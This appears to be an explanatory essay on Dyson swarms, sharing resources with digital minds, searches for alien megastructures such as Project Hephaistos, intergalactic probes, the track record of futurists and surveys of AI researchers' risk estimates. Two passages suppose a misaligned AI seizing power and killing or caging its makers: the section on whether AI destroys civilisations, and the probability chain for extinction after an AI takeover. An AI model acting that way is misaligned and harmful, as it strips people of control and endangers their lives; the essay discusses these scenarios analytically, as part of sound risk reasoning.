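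Bostrom thinks life could still be very good. People could feel far more pleasure than now, appreciate beauty more deeply and take part in activities for their own sake. They could also set themselves goals, as golfers do when they agree to use clubs instead of carrying the ball to the hole. Many readers will find this a poor substitute for being needed, because players can drop an invented goal whenever they get bored. Bostrom replies that some real purposes would remain. If your friend wants you in particular to sing at her wedding, a machine can't do it for you, however well it sings. Such requests may not be enough to fill a life of thousands of years. He also considers changing people's brains so that they never get bored, but somebody who can make any activity fascinating has little reason to choose one over another.

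### Sharing with digital minds

Dividing the Sun among eight billion people assumes that only humans have a claim to it. Shulman and Bostrom question this in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* (2021). If software can be conscious, some digital minds might get much more wellbeing than humans from the same resources. They could think faster, need fewer resources to live, or feel more intense joy than any human can. If resources should go wherever they do the most good, nearly all of them would then go to digital minds.

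Shulman and Bostrom suggest that a compromise could satisfy both sides almost completely. If digital minds received 99.99% of the resources, they would have nearly everything, and humans could still be fantastically rich on the other 0.01%. For the Sun alone, that comes to

10⁻⁴ × 3.8 × 10²⁶ W ÷ 8 × 10⁹ ≈ 5 × 10¹² W

for each person, or about a quarter of the world's present energy use.

Many people could reject the reasoning behind this division because they think every person has equal rights, regardless of their capacity for pleasure. It's also uncertain whether software feels anything. If it doesn't, humanity would be giving 99.99% of the Sun to machines that can't enjoy it. If it does and humans keep everything, they might create and exploit more conscious beings than have ever lived. *The most important thing we'll ever do* warns of this kind of error because digital minds throughout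 the universe would have to live with their makers' mistakes. The essay concludes that nobody should trust whoever happens to reach space first to decide such questions.

Equal votes wouldn't settle the matter either, because software can copy itself. A thousand digital citizens that doubled every month would outnumber humanity in less than two years. Shulman and Bostrom therefore expect that a society with equal votes for digital minds would have to control how they reproduce. Each group of copies could instead share a single vote, but copies that had lived apart for a century could reasonably object that they were no longer the same person.

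## What does the absence of visible alien megastructures tell us?

If Dyson swarms are easy to build and worth having, some other civilisation should have built one by now. Armstrong and Sandberg cite an estimate that three-quarters of the stars in our galaxy that could have planets with complex life are older than the Sun. Yet astronomers have found no convincing sign of a swarm. This is a version of the Fermi paradox, named after the physicist Enrico Fermi, who reportedly asked in 1950 where everybody was. How much we can infer from the lack of visible swarms depends on how thoroughly astronomers have looked and how easily a civilisation could spread.

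### Searching for waste heat

As Dyson pointed out, a swarm has to radiate its waste heat as infrared light. Curtis, Rowland and colleagues (2026), in *The Ĝ Infrared Search for Extraterrestrial Civilizations with Large Energy Supplies. V*, write the balance as

α + ε = γ + ν′

where α is the fraction of the starlight that the swarm absorbs and γ is what it gives off as heat. Energy from other sources is ε, and ν′ is energy that leaves in other forms, such as radio beams. Astronomers usually assume that ε and ν′ are negligible, so the heat equals the absorbed light. A star with a partial swarm would look too dim in visible light and much too bright in the mid-infrared, where ordinary stars are faint.

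Suazo, Zackrisson and colleagues (2024), in *Project Hephaistos*, looked for this combination around stars within about 1,000 light years. They calculated how 265 ordinary stars would look with swarms of various sizes and temperatures, then compared the resulting 220,745 models with data from three sky surveys. The European satellite Gaia provided distances and visible-light measurements, the 2MASS survey covered the near-infrared, and NASA's WISE satellite covered the mid-infrared.

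| Requirement | Stars left |
|---|---|
| Within about 1,000 light years and in all three surveys | About 5 million |
| Detected by WISE at 12 and 22 microns | About 320,000 |
| Brightness close to that of a model | 11,243 |
| Not in a dusty nebula, according to an image classifier | 5,732 |
| No sign of youth, unreliable distance or blurred shape | 5,137 |
| Strong enough infrared signal | 368 |
| No obvious problem in the images | 7 |

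Of the 361 stars that failed the final inspection, 328 overlapped with another object. The seven that passed were all red dwarfs, which are small, cool stars. Their light was consistent with swarms covering 3% to 16% of the star, but Suazo and colleagues warned that it was premature to conclude that swarms were the cause.

### Galaxies behind the candidates

The warning was justified. *Background Contamination of the Project Hephaistos Dyson Spheres Candidates* (Ren, Garrett and Siemion, 2024) reported radio sources close to three of the seven stars, A, B and G. Red dwarfs rarely emit detectable radio waves, but distant galaxies with active black holes often do. *High-resolution imaging of the radio source associated with Project Hephaistos* (2025) used sharper radio images to show that the source near G was such a galaxy. WISE blurs together objects less than about 6 to 12 arcseconds apart,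 so a dusty galaxy behind a star can make the star seem to glow in the infrared.

The James Webb Space Telescope settled two more cases, D and E. Zackrisson, Bik and colleagues (2026), in the fourth *Project Hephaistos* paper, found a galaxy about one arcsecond from each star. A swarm would have been too close to its star for the telescope to separate them. Ren, Garrett and colleagues (2026), in *Archival Diagnostics for Potential Background Contaminants of Project Hephaistos Dyson Sphere Candidates*, report strong evidence of background objects for B and C, suggestive evidence for A and marginal evidence for F. Their method gave no clear sign of a background object for D, where the telescope found a galaxy, so the weaker evidence for A and F is hardly a reason to suspect swarms there. The stars themselves look like ordinary red dwarfs, according to Korn, Suazo and colleagues (2026), in the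 third *Project Hephaistos* paper.

Suazo and colleagues considered this danger but underestimated it. They calculated that about 12 stars in every million would have a suitable galaxy behind them, which makes about two among the 200,000 stars with good infrared detections. But Zackrisson and colleagues point out that some of those stars may have had good detections only because a galaxy was behind them. At the same rate, about 60 of the full five million stars would have a galaxy behind them. Other checks would have removed many of those 60, but chance could still easily produce seven candidates.

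The search also has gaps. Its models cover only partial swarms at 100 to 700 kelvin, and a complete swarm would hide its star from Gaia. The five million stars searched are only 0.002% of those in our galaxy. If the galaxy had 50,000 swarms, a random sample of that size would still have a 37% chance of containing none.

### Whole galaxies and lunar soil

A civilisation that had spread through its galaxy would be easier to notice. Curtis and colleagues modelled the stars, dust and central black holes of 129 nearby galaxies, using brightness measurements in 24 bands from ultraviolet to infrared. To test the method, they added simulated swarms to the data. In galaxies that form few new stars, they could detect swarms that absorbed at least 4–5% of the starlight. They could explain the light from all the real galaxies without a swarm. They conclude with 95% confidence that fewer than 2.6% of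 galaxies have swarms that absorb a quarter of their starlight.

For quiet galaxies without a dominant active black hole, the typical upper limit on the share of starlight that alien swarms could be capturing is below 0.3%. In a galaxy as bright as 30 billion Suns, 0.3% is still the output of 90 million Suns. These limits apply only to swarms warmer than about 100 kelvin.

Huang and colleagues (2026) used a much larger sample of about 20,000 galaxies and put the limit at 1.7–2.9% for swarms at 150 to 600 kelvin. Curtis and colleagues object that these percentages don't describe any individual galaxy, because Huang and colleagues divided a typical limit on waste heat by the brightness of a standard galaxy like the Milky Way. The sample also left out galaxies whose infrared colours suggest intense star formation or an active black hole, but a galaxy full of swarms might have the same colours.

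Infrared searches can detect a swarm only if it still existed when the light we receive left it, and an abandoned swarm would soon break up as its parts collided. Pinault, Lacki and colleagues (2026), in *Micron-Scale Technosignatures*, therefore propose looking for the remains on the Moon, where dust has collected for about four billion years. They calculate that tough grains about 0.3 microns in radius could drift thousands of light years between stars, and that a few could survive landing.

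Nobody has carried out this search. Finding no artificial grains in a cubic metre of lunar soil would rule out the possibility that Sun-like stars typically release more than about a tenth of an Earth mass of durable artificial debris over the history of the galaxy. That mass is nearly twice Mercury's and over 9,000 times that of the lightest floating bubble at Mercury's distance. The test could therefore exclude a galaxy where most civilisations grind up planets, but not one where they build and maintain lightweight swarms.

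### Six hours of sunlight

Electromagnetic launchers powered by Armstrong and Sandberg's swarm would accelerate self-copying probes to full speed toward other galaxies, so each probe would carry fuel only for slowing down on arrival. It would also carry a 30-gram replicator that could land on an asteroid and start building. Armstrong and Sandberg chose this weight partly by comparison with acorns, which can weigh one gram and grow into trees.

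The six-hour figure is for probes with fusion rockets that travel at 80% of the speed of light. At that speed they could reach 762 million galaxies, and two probes would go to each. One 15-tonne probe needs 9 × 10²⁰ joules, so the total is

1.52 × 10⁹ × 9 × 10²⁰ J ≈ 1.4 × 10³⁰ J

The launchers waste half their energy, and the collectors turn only a third of the sunlight into power, so the Sun must supply six times the useful energy the launchers deliver. It emits that much in six hours. The table compares this with other rockets and with a 500-tonne replicator based on a cautious 1980 design.

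| Rocket | Speed (share of light speed) | Galaxies reached | Probes per galaxy | Sunlight needed, 30 g replicator | Sunlight needed, 500 t replicator |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fission | 50% | 116 million | 2 | 30 minutes | 938 years |
| Fusion | 80% | 762 million | 2 | 6 hours | 11,400 years |
| Antimatter | 99% | 4.1 billion | 40 | 2.3 hours | 4,390 years |

Probes launched with the energy of six hours of sunlight would reach fewer than a fifth of the galaxies that faster probes could. The replicator's mass also matters a great deal.

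Armstrong and Sandberg consider rocket efficiency and intergalactic dust their weakest assumptions. A rocket's starting mass grows exponentially as its exhaust gets slower. If the fusion exhaust were half as fast, a 15-tonne probe would have to weigh six million tonnes, and the six hours needed to power the launches would become about 280 years. Dust matters most at 99% of light speed, when a grain of about a billionth of a gram could destroy a probe. On their estimate of the dust, about one probe in 31 would survive the longest journeys. With ten times as much dust, only about one in 10¹⁵ would survive, and they concede that travel beyond our local group of galaxies would become problematic. They also left out possible improvements, such as shields and magnetic sails that would brake against a galaxy's magnetic field.

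Aliens could have used the same methods to reach us. If they set out two billion years ago at half the speed of light, they could have come from any of 2.6 million galaxies. If they set out five billion years ago at 99% of light speed, the number rises to 388 million. Crossing our own galaxy at a tenth of light speed takes a million years, so Vidal and colleagues calculate that a single long-lived civilisation could have crossed it 4,500 times since the Earth formed. Michael Hart in 1975 and Frank Tipler in 1980 used similar reasoning to argue that we are alone. Vidal and colleagues reject this conclusion because hardly anyone has searched systematically for probes or traces of past visits.

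### Nobody there, or nobody expanding

The simplest explanation is that intelligent life is extremely rare. Armstrong and Sandberg think their result weakens this explanation, because intelligent life would have to be rare enough to leave millions of galaxies empty, not just one. But scientists' estimates of how often life begins differ by many powers of ten. In *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox* (2018), Sandberg, Eric Drexler and Toby Ord included this uncertainty in their calculation instead of multiplying single best guesses. After accounting for the fact that we haven't detected aliens, they put the chance that we are alone in our galaxy at 53–99.6%, and in the observable universe at 39–85%, so on their figures the absence of visible megastructures isn't particularly surprising.

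Civilisations might instead be common but destroy themselves, though they would have to do so very reliably. Suppose each of the 2.6 million galaxies had produced one civilisation in time to reach us at half the speed of light. For at least an even chance that none would arrive, each civilisation's chance of launching probes here would have to be below about one in 3.7 million. Armstrong and Sandberg add that the dangerous period between inventing risky technology and sending out probes could be as short as a few decades.

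The same calculation applies if civilisations survive but choose to stay at home, since restraint would have to be nearly universal to explain the absence. But a technical obstacle would stop everyone. If no machine can copy itself from raw rock or work after a billion years in space, nobody can spread between galaxies. The absence of visible swarms is therefore some evidence that the engineering is harder than it looks in theory, but only to the extent that we had reason to expect aliens.

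Alien civilisations might also be hiding. Armstrong and Sandberg think that seizing the universe discreetly would be only slightly harder than doing it openly, since a few small collectors in each galaxy could power the probes. One early civilisation could have put probes everywhere to stop others from building visibly. This would require only one lasting decision, rather than millions of civilisations all choosing to hide.

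### Waiting for the cold

Sandberg, Armstrong and the astronomer Milan Ćirković suggested in 2017 that advanced civilisations may be dormant, waiting for the universe to cool. Erasing a bit of information takes less energy at lower temperatures, and the radiation that fills space will cool from about 3 kelvin to around 10⁻³⁰ kelvin in roughly a trillion years. By waiting, a civilisation could perform up to 10³⁰ times as much computation with the same energy. The researchers called this the aestivation hypothesis, after animals that sleep through hot summers.

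In a 2019 reply, Robin Hanson and the physicists Charles Bennett and Jess Riedel argued that this misapplies the physics. The calculation assumes that a computer can get rid of its entropy, or disorder, only by passing it to the background radiation. But today's universe contains vast amounts of matter that is far from maximum entropy and could absorb the computer's entropy at any time. Each bit of entropy the computer sheds adds one bit to that matter, however cold the sky is, which removes the main reason to wait.

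Even if a civilisation would benefit from delaying its computation, that would not be a reason to delay expansion. Distant galaxies are moving permanently out of reach, so it should collect its resources first and then leave guards to protect them. If such a civilisation exists, we would have to be living unnoticed inside its territory or beyond its reach.

### Hanson's "grabby aliens"

Hanson and three colleagues proposed in 2021 that we see no other civilisations because we are early. They assumed that intelligent life must pass through several very unlikely steps, so it becomes more common as planets age. Small stars can last for trillions of years, so most civilisations would arise far in the future. Hanson and his colleagues explain our early date by proposing that "grabby" civilisations are filling the universe and preventing new ones from arising where they settle, so a civilisation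 like ours can appear only before the grabby ones arrive.

Fast expansion also explains why we don't see alien civilizations. Suppose one sets out from a billion light years away at 80% of the speed of light. If we ignore the expansion of space, its light reaches us after a billion years and its probes after 1.25 billion, so we could see it for only 250 million years before it arrives. At half the speed of light, we would have a billion years to notice it.

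Hanson and colleagues estimate that grabby civilisations already control 40–50% of the universe's volume and that we might meet one in 200 million to two billion years. These figures depend heavily on humanity having appeared early in the universe's history. If planets around small stars can't support intelligent life, the timing of our appearance needs much less explanation.

### Does AI destroy civilisations?

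Some people think AI destroys civilisations before they can spread. Michael Garrett, an astronomer who worked on the radio sources near the seven stars, argued in 2024 that AI might limit technological civilisations to less than 200 years. He suggested that AI advances faster than their ability to settle other planets, which leaves them nowhere else to survive a disaster.

But an AI that killed its makers and then expanded would be as visible as they would have been. Its collectors would still need to lose heat, and its probes would travel no more slowly. An AI catastrophe therefore explains the missing swarms only if the AI doesn't expand either. The machines might destroy each other in a war, or they might kill the people who maintain them before they can run their own factories, and then break down. An AI might also have a goal that it can achieve at home.

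The absence of visible alien megastructures gives no reason to think that AI is more likely to kill us and expand than to serve us while we expand, because it counts equally against both. Suppose that every civilisation meets the same fate and that, before looking at the sky, someone gives a 40% chance to AIs that kill their makers and expand, 40% to makers who keep control and expand, and 20% to nobody expanding. If civilisations are so common that any expansion would be visible, an empty sky rules out the first two. If they are so rare that we wouldn't expect to see any expansion anyway, the probabilities stay the same. In between, the first two become less likely by the same factor.

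## How can the plausibility of such scenarios be judged?

The statement that a superintelligence will surround the Sun with collectors combines several claims, and people often defend one of them against objections to another. The table lists four of these claims separately.

| Claim | For a Dyson swarm | How to check it |
|---|---|---|
| Physics allows it | Collectors can orbit or float, and the planets contain enough material | Calculation |
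| Somebody could build it | Machines can mine, refine and copy themselves far from Earth | Detailed designs, then prototypes |
| Somebody would want to | A person, a state or a machine has a use for that much energy | Arguments about goals, and the behaviour of existing systems |
| It will happen by a certain date | The swarm is complete by 2100, say | The record of similar forecasts, and waiting |

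For a swarm to exist by 2100, physics must allow it and somebody must be able and willing to build it. A swarm by 2100 therefore can't be more likely than any one of these conditions, and it may be far less likely. In 1974 the physicist Gerard O'Neill published designs for rotating space colonies and gave 1988 as the earliest date for the first one, which would house 10,000 people. The basic physics still looks sound, but nobody has started to build a colony.

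### Working out what could be built

Eric Drexler, an American engineer known for his work on molecular machines, coined the term "exploratory engineering" for the study of things that known physics allows but nobody can yet make. The aim is to show that at least one design would work, so the designer can choose crude parts and allow large safety margins, and doesn't have to guess which design people will eventually prefer.

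Drexler's *Nanosystems* (1992) describes machines that would assemble products molecule by molecule. More than thirty years later, nobody has built a general-purpose machine of that kind. The chemist Richard Smalley argued that no mechanical hand could control the necessary reactions, and Drexler replied that he had never proposed the design Smalley was attacking. Neither could prove the other wrong without a prototype.

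Armstrong and Sandberg add a condition to Drexler's method. A technique must be compatible with known physics, and future human scientists must also plausibly be able to reach it. They concede that it is much easier to establish the first than the second. To get from one to the other, they make two assumptions:

- Over the long term, people can do anything that happens in nature.
- Any task that somebody can perform, a machine can perform automatically.

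Living things copy themselves and brains think, so under the first assumption people will eventually have self-copying machines and artificial intelligence. Under the second, builders can do a job of any size if they have enough time and energy and the equipment to make more equipment. Armstrong and Sandberg expect self-copying machines and AI to be available "over the next few millennia", and their 31-year schedule for Mercury begins once the machines exist.

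Examples from nature are better evidence that something is possible than of how hard it would be to build. Armstrong and Sandberg chose the weight of their replicator partly by looking at the acorn, which needs soil, water and air and would not grow on an asteroid. They acknowledge the harsher surroundings and imagine a machine with a centipede-like body and something like roots. Their 500-tonne alternative, which Robert Freitas designed in 1980, would take 500 years to copy itself, so 44 doublings would take 22,000 years.

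Designers can also get the physics wrong by leaving out a limit, as Armstrong and Sandberg did with heat in the Mercury plan. But they had published their numbers, so a critic could find the omission and calculate a slower schedule. That is a large advantage over scenarios without calculations.

### How much would AI speed things up?

Exploratory engineers usually leave open how long a technology would take to develop. Jean-Stanislas Denain and Anson Ho, researchers at an institute that studies trends in AI, want to fill this gap. In Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026), they complain that people have thought hard about how capable AIs might become but hardly at all about how difficult particular technologies are. They propose three steps:

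1. Choose a technology and define it concretely, such as a probe that lands in another star system, copies itself from local material and launches the copies at a large fraction of the speed of light.
2. State what the AIs can do, how many there are, how fast they run and what physical equipment they control.
3. Estimate how long these AIs would need to develop the technology, or what resources it would take.

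An invented example shows why the last step matters. Suppose a self-copying mine needs 20 prototypes, one after another, and each takes six months to design and six months to build and test. Human engineers would finish in 20 years. AIs that design a hundred times faster would cut each design to under two days, but the whole project would still take

20 × (0.005 + 0.5) ≈ 10 years

and making the AIs faster still would save almost nothing. They would have to test several prototypes at once, shorten the tests or get by with fewer prototypes. How much they could do so depends on the technology as well as on how intelligent they are.

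One of the three objections the essay answers is that people have already done this work. Epoch AI replies that most have studied something else. A forecast that the world economy will grow a hundredfold, for example, doesn't show whether anyone will be able to upload a brain. Denain and Ho could think of only one public example of the kind of work they want, Binder's design for a fast-growing solar power system.

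Another objection is that the future is too uncertain. Here they point to two successes. In 1903 the Russian schoolteacher Konstantin Tsiolkovsky worked out how fast a rocket can go. If it throws out exhaust at speed u and its mass falls from m₀ to m₁ as it burns fuel, it gains a speed of

v = u ln(m₀ / m₁)

Escaping from the Earth takes a speed of about 11.2 kilometres a second, ignoring air resistance and the pull of gravity during the climb. Burning hydrogen with oxygen gives an exhaust speed of about 4.4 kilometres a second, so the rocket must start out about 13 times as heavy as it ends up, which is difficult but feasible. With gunpowder, which gives about 0.8 kilometres a second, it would have to start out more than a million times as heavy. Forty-one years before any rocket reached space, Tsiolkovsky concluded that liquid fuel could take people there.

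In 1945, the writer Arthur C. Clarke proposed relaying radio signals around the world through three satellites, each staying above a fixed point on the equator. This was about 19 years before the first satellite was put in such an orbit. He was right about the orbit, but he expected the stations to have crews living on board.

Denain and Ho admit that they picked these cases to make their point and that the failures might support a much more pessimistic view. Both cases were also easier than a swarm, because neither needed a machine that could build copies of itself from rock, and a few large organisations could build the hardware in ordinary factories.

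The remaining objection is that nobody can predict what a superintelligence would do. Epoch AI answers by considering a minimum case of a billion AIs, each about as good as the best human experts. If they could develop a technology within a few years, a billion much cleverer AIs surely could too. But if the expert-level AIs would fail, the cleverer ones might still succeed, so the analysis can't show that a superintelligence would be slow. Only physical limits, such as how fast a hot surface can radiate heat, set a minimum time however intelligent the builder is.

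### How well have past futurists done?

Holden Karnofsky, who then helped run the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, wanted to know whether long-range prediction is hopeless. He paid the research firm Arb to score predictions by the science-fiction writers Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein, whom he chose because they are famous for their stories rather than for being right. Arb scored the predictions it found in about a third of their nonfiction. The table, from Karnofsky's *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine*, covers predictions made at least 30 years ahead. The last column counts only those that went beyond the trends of their time or were unusually detailed.

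| Writer | Correct | Incorrect | Unclear | Correct, leaving out unclear ones | Correct among difficult ones |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asimov | 23 | 29 | 14 | 44% | 10 of 21 |
| Clarke | 129 | 148 | 48 | 47% | 14 of 24 |
| Heinlein | 19 | 41 | 7 | 32% | 1 of 17 |

In 1964 Asimov predicted that by 2014 only unmanned ships would have landed on Mars, and that people would read documents on their phone screens. He also expected ground vehicles to hover. In 1960 Clarke thought that huge factories might soon use fusion power to extract metals from the sea. In Arb's report on the project, *Scoring the Big 3's predictive performance*, Leech (2022) judges that the three "weren't great, but weren't terrible either". Counting unclear predictions as failures would lower their scores to 35%, 40% and 28%.

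Dan Luu, a software engineer, reached a much harsher verdict when he scored people on Wikipedia's list of futurists. He gave the inventor Ray Kurzweil 7%, the physicist Michio Kaku 3% and the business author Patrick Dixon 10%. Few of O'Neill's predictions have come due, but Luu found that those did badly too. *Dan Luu futurist prediction methods and accuracy*, a forum post on this work, notes that he disagrees with Karnofsky and counts the results as evidence against today's very long-range predictions.

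Some of the disagreement comes from how people score the predictions. Kurzweil claimed to be right 86% of the time. An admirer cited a published list of predictions to support that claim, and Luu's figure of 7% is for the same list. Karnofsky summarizes other assessments, which covered the predictions Kurzweil made in 1999. About as many of the predictions for 2009 were true as false, but for 2019 the false ones outnumbered the true ones by almost three to one.

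Luu is more useful on why forecasters go wrong. The poor forecasters he reviewed applied one or two big ideas to every subject, knew little about the details and rarely studied their own mistakes. Kurzweil's big idea was that exponential growth continues because a new technology always takes over when an old one stalls. In 2001 this led him to predict that within ten years life expectancy would be rising by more than a year every year. The more accurate forecasters knew their fields deeply, though Luu chose them from memory, which he admits could bias the comparison. His warning still applies to a swarm, because a schedule of 44 equal doublings is an exponential extrapolation, and its plausibility depends on whether the engineering supports each doubling.

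Muehlhauser (2019) explains in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* why even careful scoring can't settle how much to trust predictions. Old forecasts are often too vague to score. One from 1964 predicted "sophisticated, high-IQ machines" by 2000 without defining them. Forecasters seldom said how confident they were, and nobody recorded what a simple rule, such as continuing the current trend, would have predicted. Without that baseline, it's hard to know whether a score of 45% is impressive.

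A later assessment gave roughly the same score to *The Year 2000* (1967), by the American strategists Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener. In *Evaluation of some technology forecasts from “The Year 2000”* (2016), Luke Muehlhauser takes Kahn and Wiener to have been 90–95% confident, and therefore badly overconfident. Karnofsky is more impressed that people can be right almost half the time about interesting questions. Both could be right, since a guess can be useful and still overconfident. But almost all these predictions concern a single technology, within about fifty years, in a world run by humans. The scenarios in this field combine many such predictions and extend into a period when humans may no longer be making the decisions.

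### How detail misleads

In 1982 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked professional forecasters how likely it was that the United States and the Soviet Union would suspend diplomatic relations the following year. They asked another group how likely it was that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and relations would be suspended. The second group gave the higher probability, although the two events together can't be more likely than the suspension alone. The added detail made the scenario easier to imagine.

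A long scenario can mislead in the same way. Suppose a story has five steps, and each has an 80% chance of happening once the earlier ones have happened. Every step seems likely, but the chance of the whole story is

0.8⁵ ≈ 33%

Now suppose there are three independent ways to reach the same result, each with a chance of only 30%. The chance that at least one of them works is

1 − 0.7³ ≈ 66%

So a result that depends on several unlikely routes can be twice as likely as a story made entirely of likely steps.

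Both calculations are easy to misuse. If the three routes all depend on the same uncertain fact, they may succeed or fail together, and the chance then falls back to 30%. If somebody gives each of the five steps an 80% chance without considering the others, and all five depend on the same fact, the chance of the whole story could be as high as 80%. Dividing almost any story into enough steps can also make it look improbable. Twenty steps at 90% each come to 12%, but somebody who has watched the first ten succeed might reasonably give each of the others 99%.

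Extinction after an AI takeover starts as a chain and ends with several routes. Somebody has to build a superintelligence, it has to be misaligned, and it has to take over. After that, people could die in the struggle, from the side effects of industry or because of what the AI wants to do with them, as in Greenblatt's estimate. With an invented chance of 50% for each step in the chain and 30% for each cause of death, the total is

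0.5³ × 0.66 ≈ 8%

This treats the causes of death as independent, which they aren't, because an AI that strongly wanted to protect people would try to prevent all of them. An argument about whether an AI would want to protect people therefore matters more than a longer list of ways to die.

There are many routes into a zoo-like future. An AI might seize power and spare people, people might hand power over, or they might lose it gradually without anyone taking it. But people would then have to stay both powerless and alive, and that condition has to hold for every year the arrangement lasts. The particular zoo at the end of *AI 2027*, where bioengineered creatures sit at desks and approve of everything, is much less likely than the broader outcome in which humans or their descendants live on under machines. *AI 2027* presents it as only one illustration, but readers may remember the creatures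 better than that caveat.

A Dyson swarm is a chain in which many steps have alternatives. The material could come from Mercury or the asteroids, and the collectors could orbit or float. Armstrong and Sandberg present their whole plan as a series of required designs and argue that it is robust because most of them have substitutes. The arithmetic supports this when the substitutes are independent. If each of the five steps has a second method that also works 80% of the time, a step fails only 4% of the time, and the chance for the whole chain rises from 33% to

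0.96⁵ ≈ 82%

But every plan for a swarm shares some steps. All of them need industry that can copy itself in space, so if the chance of ever having such industry is 50%, the chance of a swarm is at most 50%, however many sources of metal there are. The demand for energy must also last through all 44 doublings. A swarm is more likely if the scenario sets no date for it, because if one builder gives up, another can try a thousand years later.

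### What surveys ask

Since 2016 the research group AI Impacts has surveyed people who publish in leading AI conferences and journals. It collected the answers for its latest survey in December 2024 and published them in September 2026 as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. The survey asked how likely it was that future AI advances would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) gives this wording for the previous survey, in 2023.

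The median answer was 10%, up from 5% in 2023, and the average was 18.3%, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report. When AI Impacts combined the 1,489 answers to three versions of the question, 51% of researchers gave a chance of at least 10%, and 26% gave a chance of at least 25%. Invitations went to nearly 20,000 addresses, and about a tenth of recipients replied. Researchers at leading AI companies are probably underrepresented because those companies now publish less.

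The results show that worry about the worst outcomes is common among AI researchers. They don't show which outcome the researchers fear, because the question combines extinction with permanent disempowerment. Someone who expects everyone to die could give the same answer as someone who expects humans to live comfortably under AI control.

Estimates vary greatly depending on who is asked and exactly what the question is. The organisers of a debate on AI risk at Harvard University asked their self-selected audience a similar question, worded slightly differently, and the average answer before the event was 50.5%. In a 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, the median AI specialist gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. The median superforecaster, meaning someone with an excellent record on short-term questions, gave 0.38%. The tournament counted a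 population below 5,000 as extinction, so a scenario in which AI kept 5,000 or more people in a zoo would have counted as survival.

More recent questions vary just as much. In the spring of 2026 the same institute asked how likely AI was to cause a catastrophe that killed at least 10% of the world's people, so a loss of control that killed no one wouldn't count. This is according to Insider.gr's *Bloomberg*, a Greek summary of an article by that news agency. In October 2026 the news site Cybernews asked 103 researchers about AI's long-run effect on humanity. According to Playtech.ro's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, 48.5% expected it to be very or fairly good, 19.4% somewhat negative and 9.7% extremely negative. About 6% said that superintelligence already exists, which suggests that respondents understood the term very differently.

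Older surveys had similar problems. Vincent Müller and Bostrom's *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (2025), an online edition of a survey from 2012 and 2013, reports a 31% chance that the arrival of superintelligence would turn out bad or extremely bad for humanity. Müller and Bostrom warn that they wanted to measure perceptions, not make well-founded predictions.

Forecasting projects mostly ask about the near future, so that they can soon check the answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, for example, asks when an AI will succeed 80% of the time at software tasks that take an expert eight hours. The median answer was 2030 among experts and 2028 among superforecasters. Even with such questions, the wording can cause confusion. The discussion below *Introducing LEAP*, a post about the same panel of experts, describes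 how the institute had to correct a figure of 23% for rapid AI progress by 2030. The experts had estimated what share of the panel would later say that progress had been rapid, which is different from the probability that a majority would say so. If everyone were certain that exactly 23% would say so, that probability would be zero.

None of these questions is about whether a machine would dismantle Mercury, keep humans in reserves or store them as software. People who train AI models know more than most about how capable the next models will be, but that gives them no special knowledge of how to cool a planet, or what a mind that has redesigned itself several times would value. They also can't learn from the results of their forecasts, as weather forecasters do. Extinction would leave nobody to check the forecasts, and survival would favour a forecaster who gave extinction a 5% chance over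 one who gave it 10% by a factor of only 0.95 ÷ 0.90, or about 1.06.

### What outside critics say

In *More Everything Forever* (2025), the science journalist and trained astrophysicist Adam Becker attacks the whole genre, arguing that talk of superintelligence and space empires reduces every problem to one of technology, suits people who profit from endless growth and promises an escape from death. *The Same Old Fantasies Behind AI and New Technology* (Farrell, 2025), a review of the book, presents AI as the latest means of making the impossible seem possible. It compares the believers to Renaissance alchemists, who persuaded the emperor Rudolf II to waste his realm's money on the search for the Philosopher's Stone.

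The criticism that writers choose futures because they are thrilling or profitable fits part of the history. The Dyson sphere came from a novel, and some of the people who now predict vast industries in space are raising money to build them. If writers do choose futures this way, the published scenarios will be a poor sample of what could happen, and a long list of them shouldn't count as evidence.

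Fisher and Severini (2025), in *Making AI Inevitable*, make a more measured case. They divide the debate into "transformationalists", who expect AI to change society profoundly, and "skeptics", who don't, and argue that the two sides disagree less about the technology than about three questions that no experiment can settle:

- Can something that isn't alive be intelligent, and could we recognise it if it were?
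- How far ahead does it make sense to predict technology?
- Will innovation keep speeding up, hold steady or stall as new obstacles appear?

They find that people who expect growth without limit and people who expect it to level off have both put their faith in simple curves. In the first decade of the twentieth century, the historian Henry Adams extrapolated from the growth of coal mining and expected progress to become "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest. The physicist Theodore Modis, who thinks that growth always levels off, predicted in 2005 that internet use would settle at about 72%. It has since reached about 92% in the United States.

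Fisher and Severini also doubt that surveys are an independent check on these beliefs. In Müller and Bostrom's survey, only 31% of those invited replied, and about two-thirds of the respondents came from conferences that the survey's organisers had run. Researchers who grew up with predictions of runaway progress may just be repeating them in their answers, which then look like evidence.

Fisher and Severini put a heavy burden of proof on people who believe that AI will soon transform society, because that belief requires particular answers to all three questions. Someone who claims only that a swarm is possible carries less of that burden. A machine doesn't need to understand anything in the philosopher's sense to design a mine. A swarm also doesn't need innovation to accelerate forever, since a fixed set of machines that can copy themselves could double 44 times without any new invention.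 But anyone who predicts when the machines will exist must defend a view about the pace of invention. Beliefs about dates can also change the outcome. Fisher and Severini warn that if enough governments and companies think AI of this kind is inevitable, they will race to build it first, and the race may bring it about.

Defenders of these scenarios can reply that an argument doesn't become false because its author has a motive or because it resembles a story. Tsiolkovsky credited Jules Verne's novels with starting his interest in space, and hoped that leaving the Earth would make humanity perfect and immortal, but his rocket equation is still correct. Even the alchemists were right that one metal can become another, though their methods were wrong. In 1980 physicists in California used a particle accelerator to turn bismuth into a minute amount of gold, though this cost far more than the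 gold was worth.

The reply works best for claims that other people can check. Anyone who doubts the figure for a floating mirror's weight can recalculate it, and Becker's suspicions don't affect the result. A judgement that machines will probably be kind, or that factories in space are ten years away, can't be checked this way, so readers have to rely partly on the person who makes it. They therefore have good reason to ask how that person's earlier predictions turned out and who would profit if people believed this one.
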